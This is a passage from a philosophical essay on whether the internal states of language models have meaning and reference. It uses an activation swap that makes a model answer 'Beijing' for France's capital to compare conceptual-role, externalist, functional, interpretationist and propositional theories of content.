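This theory gives interpretability research more to do than rival theories do. Piantadosi and Hill argue that researchers cannot tell which meanings a model has from its design, training data or training objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. The swap examines those relations. After one substitution, the model gave China's capital, language and continent, so the direction seems to connect to several facts. If only the capital had changed, "a cue for Paris" would have described the direction better than "France".

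Researchers have found some relations that don't fit together, which is evidence against a shared concept. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", although a person with the same false belief probably would. Swaps like the one from France to China also failed more often than they worked. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that models have some of the relations that make up human concepts, so failures like these reduce how much meaning they can attribute to a model but don't refute their theory.

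Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a more basic difficulty. Many different networks of concepts are internally consistent, so consistency can't determine which of them fits the actual world. Suppose a network contains two countries that border each other, each with one capital. It fits Norway and Sweden as well as it fits France and Spain. Adding rivers, languages and wars would rule out Norway and Sweden, but only for someone who already knew what "river" and "war" stood for. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a possible exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of relations.

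Piantadosi and Hill give a partial answer by treating reference as one optional part of a concept's role, a part that matters for "water" but not for "justice". But reference surely matters for "France", and a network of internal relations doesn't explain how the model's concept came to be about that country.

### Reference and the speech community

Externalists hold that facts outside a speaker's head help determine what the speaker's words refer to. The standard argument is the philosopher Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water", but the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

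*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this to language models. Its main example is Luke, who knows nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads one sentence saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. He texts this to a friend. Kurt Gödel proved it, so Luke's message is false, but it is still about Peano. Luke has therefore referred to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about him is wrong. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone.

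Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by noting that Luke, unlike the ants, picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A language model also gets its names from such a community, through the text it trains on. Bender and Koller see only forms in that text, but Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the forms have histories, and that a history can fix what a word refers to even if the speaker has no access to it. They imagine someone called Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to write fluent messages, most people would probably accept that his words referred to things outside the chamber.

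Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that this removes one objection without proving that models refer. A model would also have to belong to the speech community in the relevant sense. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have meaning only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. The paper points out that externalism doesn't remove this requirement, because a person can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature. It accepts that people can gain knowledge from a chatbot's replies, so the usefulness of the replies can't settle whether they have meaning.

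Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this kind of objection. They reply that children refer to things without thinking about reference or speech communities, so we can reasonably require at most an implicit intention to use a word as others do. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but argues that its output can still be meaningful, and true or false, because of the intentions behind its design.

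Putnam's story also shows that the swap gives an externalist little evidence about reference. If people on Twin Earth had written exactly the same texts as people on Earth, but about their own France and China, and developers there had trained a model in exactly the same way, the two models would have identical weights. The swap would change "Paris" to "Beijing" on both planets, but each model's "Beijing" would refer to the city on its own planet, if it referred to anything. No probe, lens or swap could detect the difference. The swap can show which internal state carries the subject of the question, but an externalist would need facts about history to say what that subject is. For example, an externalist would lose the grounds for saying that a name in the output refers to something if it turned out to be a random string that only looked like a name from the training text.

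### What an internal state is for

Functional accounts explain content by both a system's history and how it works. In Shea's version, a state's content depends on the correlations that explain how the system succeeds at tasks that learning or evolution has shaped it to perform. Structural accounts add that a set of states can represent things the way a map does, because relations among the states match relations among those things.

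Structural correspondences between a system's states and the world are easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour and somebody pairs them with objects so that the colour differences match some relation among the objects. The neurons wouldn't represent that relation, because nothing in the brain responds to their colour. Williams therefore requires that the system's processing respond to the relation among its states, and that the system's success depend on how well that relation matches the one in the world.

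There is some evidence that models meet the first requirement. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that certain layers turn a country into its capital by adding a particular vector. When they took the vector from a question about Poland and added it in other contexts, it turned China into "Beijing" and Somalia into "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

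The second requirement is harder to test, because researchers first have to decide what the model's task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to answer questions correctly, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

He decides between the two by looking at how the model learned. Pretraining rewards the word that actually came next, whether or not the sentence was true. When people rate replies for honesty, a false answer can be rated lower because it is false. Training on such ratings can therefore give a model a task that it fails if it gets the world wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach much the same conclusion. They add that a model doesn't need direct contact with the things it represents, just as most people don't need contact with enriched uranium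 to think about it, because both rely on a chain of testimony.

A sceptic could reasonably reply that, on subjects raters don't look up, they reward what they believe rather than what is true. If most of them thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". This is less of a problem where developers use automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A functional account might therefore support content about the world more strongly for some subjects than others, even within one model.

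For the swap, the main question is whether the model uses a match with actual geography or only with word statistics. France is a poor test case because Paris is both its capital and the city people mention most often with it. Williams suggests Australia and Nigeria, where people probably mention Sydney and Lagos more often than the capitals, Canberra and Abuja. A researcher would adjust the model's activations to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and separately to match the pairs of words that most often occur together. The adjustment that improved the model's performance more would show which match it uses. If matching the word statistics helped more, that would count against the claim that the direction represents the country.

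Chen and colleagues did something close to this in 2023. They moved activations for a city away from the values that a probe associated with its true latitude and longitude, and two models became much worse at naming the city's country. But they didn't compare this intervention with a change to the word statistics. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein argue more confidently that language models already satisfy key conditions of informational, causal, structural and function-based theories. Williams's view that content about the world is a serious possibility seems closer to what the experiments support.

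Functional accounts have the odd consequence that an exact copy of a system can lack content the original has. Philosophers illustrate this with Swampman, an exact copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains that for Shea, Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but can acquire it as he interacts with the world and learns from feedback. By the same reasoning, if a random process produced a copy of Sonnet 4.5's weights, the copy would answer "Paris", and the swap would make it answer "Beijing", but its France direction wouldn't yet represent anything. On Shea's account, content has to explain success, and the copy has no history of success to explain. People who want content to explain what a system does now may find this hard to accept.

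### Meaning in the pattern of behaviour

Interpretationists start from the whole system rather than its parts. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that make sense given those beliefs and desires. If treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well, Dennett considers the system "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, a system doesn't need an internal direction for France to have beliefs about France. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that, for interpretationists, an explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief but isn't necessary.

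The swap matters to an interpretationist because it changes what the model does. Afterwards, the model might answer "Beijing" because it believes Beijing is the capital of France, or because it took the question to be about China. The answers about language and continent also fit both explanations, although a single misreading is a simpler explanation than three false beliefs. A researcher could better distinguish these explanations by keeping the swap in place and asking which country the question mentioned, or whether Beijing is in Europe.

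The view would be hard to defend if no set of beliefs predicted a model's behaviour for long. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a change of context easily alters what a language model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Gemma's reversed answers after the conversation about chakras are an extreme case. One solution is to attribute the beliefs to something smaller than the model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation thread. The entities in two threads could then hold opposite beliefs without contradiction, although they use the same weights.

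DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Chalmers avoids the objection by speaking of "quasi-beliefs". Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief as interpretationists define a belief, but doesn't offer the definition as a theory of what beliefs are. A researcher can then say that Claude quasi-believes that Paris is the capital of France, and use this to predict its answers, without deciding whether Claude really believes it.

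### From a concept to a proposition

Chalmers also argues that finding a concept inside a model is only part of finding out what it thinks. France is a concept, while "Paris is the capital of France" is a proposition, which can be true or false. Believing, doubting and supposing are attitudes to a proposition. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even identifying the full proposition isn't enough, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have the goal of causing one.

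Chalmers calls the search for propositions and attitudes "propositional interpretability". The swap is a modest result by this standard. It replaces one concept in the model's processing of a question, but it doesn't identify a state that represents Paris as the capital of France or show that the model judges this to be true.

Chalmers describes a study in which Feng and colleagues trained one probe to detect people's names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name the model had linked to which country. Linked concepts have matching values in a particular set of directions. From a text about several people, the three probes together could produce statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). In another study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to decode propositions such as "There is a black tile on e4". When they changed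 the activations to represent a white tile there, the network's moves fit the changed board.

Both studies concern states that resemble beliefs. Chalmers doesn't see an obvious way to extend probes to goals, because training one requires correct labels and nobody has an independent list of a model's goals. The J-lens result closest to a goal is probably the experiment with options A and B, in which swapping "repeat" and "switch" reversed the model's choices. Those states behaved a little like intentions, but each was a word rather than a whole proposition.

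As a long-term aim, Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a system that would list a model's attitudes as they change. One of his imagined entries gives a chess program's goal of winning, and another its judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain move will win. For the France question, a log might contain these lines:

- **Judgement:** the user is asking for the capital of France.
- **Judgement:** Paris is the capital of France.
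- **Goal:** tell the user the answer.

If the swap made the model misread the question, the first line would change to China and the second would no longer be relevant. If it gave the model a false belief, only the second line would change. Existing methods can't yet reliably distinguish a misreading from a false belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that internal mechanisms won't be enough without behavior. It judges belief by the same four standards as Herrmann and Levinstein: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

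Externalism causes a problem for such a log, because the models on Earth and Twin Earth would need different entries despite having identical activations. Chalmers suggests also giving the interpreter facts about the environment. Alternatively, the log could record "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the system. An entry would then read "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water", which would still be good enough for most predictions.

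### Four places to look

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) traces a chain of causes from the world to a model's reply. Objects and events shape what people do, which shapes their language and so the training data. Training on that data shapes the weights, which help to produce the activations and the reply. For a conversation about France, this leaves four places where someone might look for the meaning:

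- **The weights** store what the model has learned, which Chalmers compares to a belief that a person still has while asleep.
- **The activations** are closer, in his comparison, to what a person is actively thinking.
- **The conversation text** is what the model attends to as it writes. If the user's next question is "What is its currency?", the earlier turn determines that "its" refers to France. As the ablation experiments suggested, the text can also make up for content that is missing from the activations.
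- **The users and the world outside** include France itself, the people who have written about it, and anyone who rated the model's answers.

One way to compare them is to change each one while keeping the others fixed. Only the second case in the table is a real experiment.

| What changes | Reply to the question about France's capital | Is the reply right? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: a developer edits the model to treat Lyon as the capital | "Lyon", in any conversation | No |
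| Activations: a researcher swaps France for China during one run | "Beijing", in that run only | No |
| Text: the user types "China" instead of "France" | "Beijing" | Yes, because the question has changed |
| World: France moves its capital to Lyon, and nobody retrains the model | "Paris" | No, although it was before |

The first three changes alter the reply, so they help locate the vehicle, the state that does the representing. The fourth changes none of the model's numbers but makes a true reply false. In the Twin Earth case, the numbers are also the same, but even what the model's words refer to is different. An experiment on activations can therefore be very good at finding the vehicle without showing what gives it its content.

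Money works in a similar way. A ten-euro note can be in somebody's wallet even though its value depends on a central bank having issued it and shops accepting it. Nobody could discover that value by examining the paper more closely.

Theories of meaning differ on whether the vehicle and what fixes its content are in the same place. For Piantadosi and Hill, both are mostly inside the model. The vehicle may be a single direction, but its content depends on that direction's relations to many others, which the weights maintain. For an externalist or a functionalist, the vehicle is inside the model, but much of what fixes its content is in the history of the language or the training. An interpretationist doesn't need to find a separate vehicle for each belief, because the evidence for the belief is the pattern of replies across conversations. Bender and Koller could accept every result about the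 France direction and still say that it is a vehicle for the word "France", with no connection to the country until a person reads the reply.
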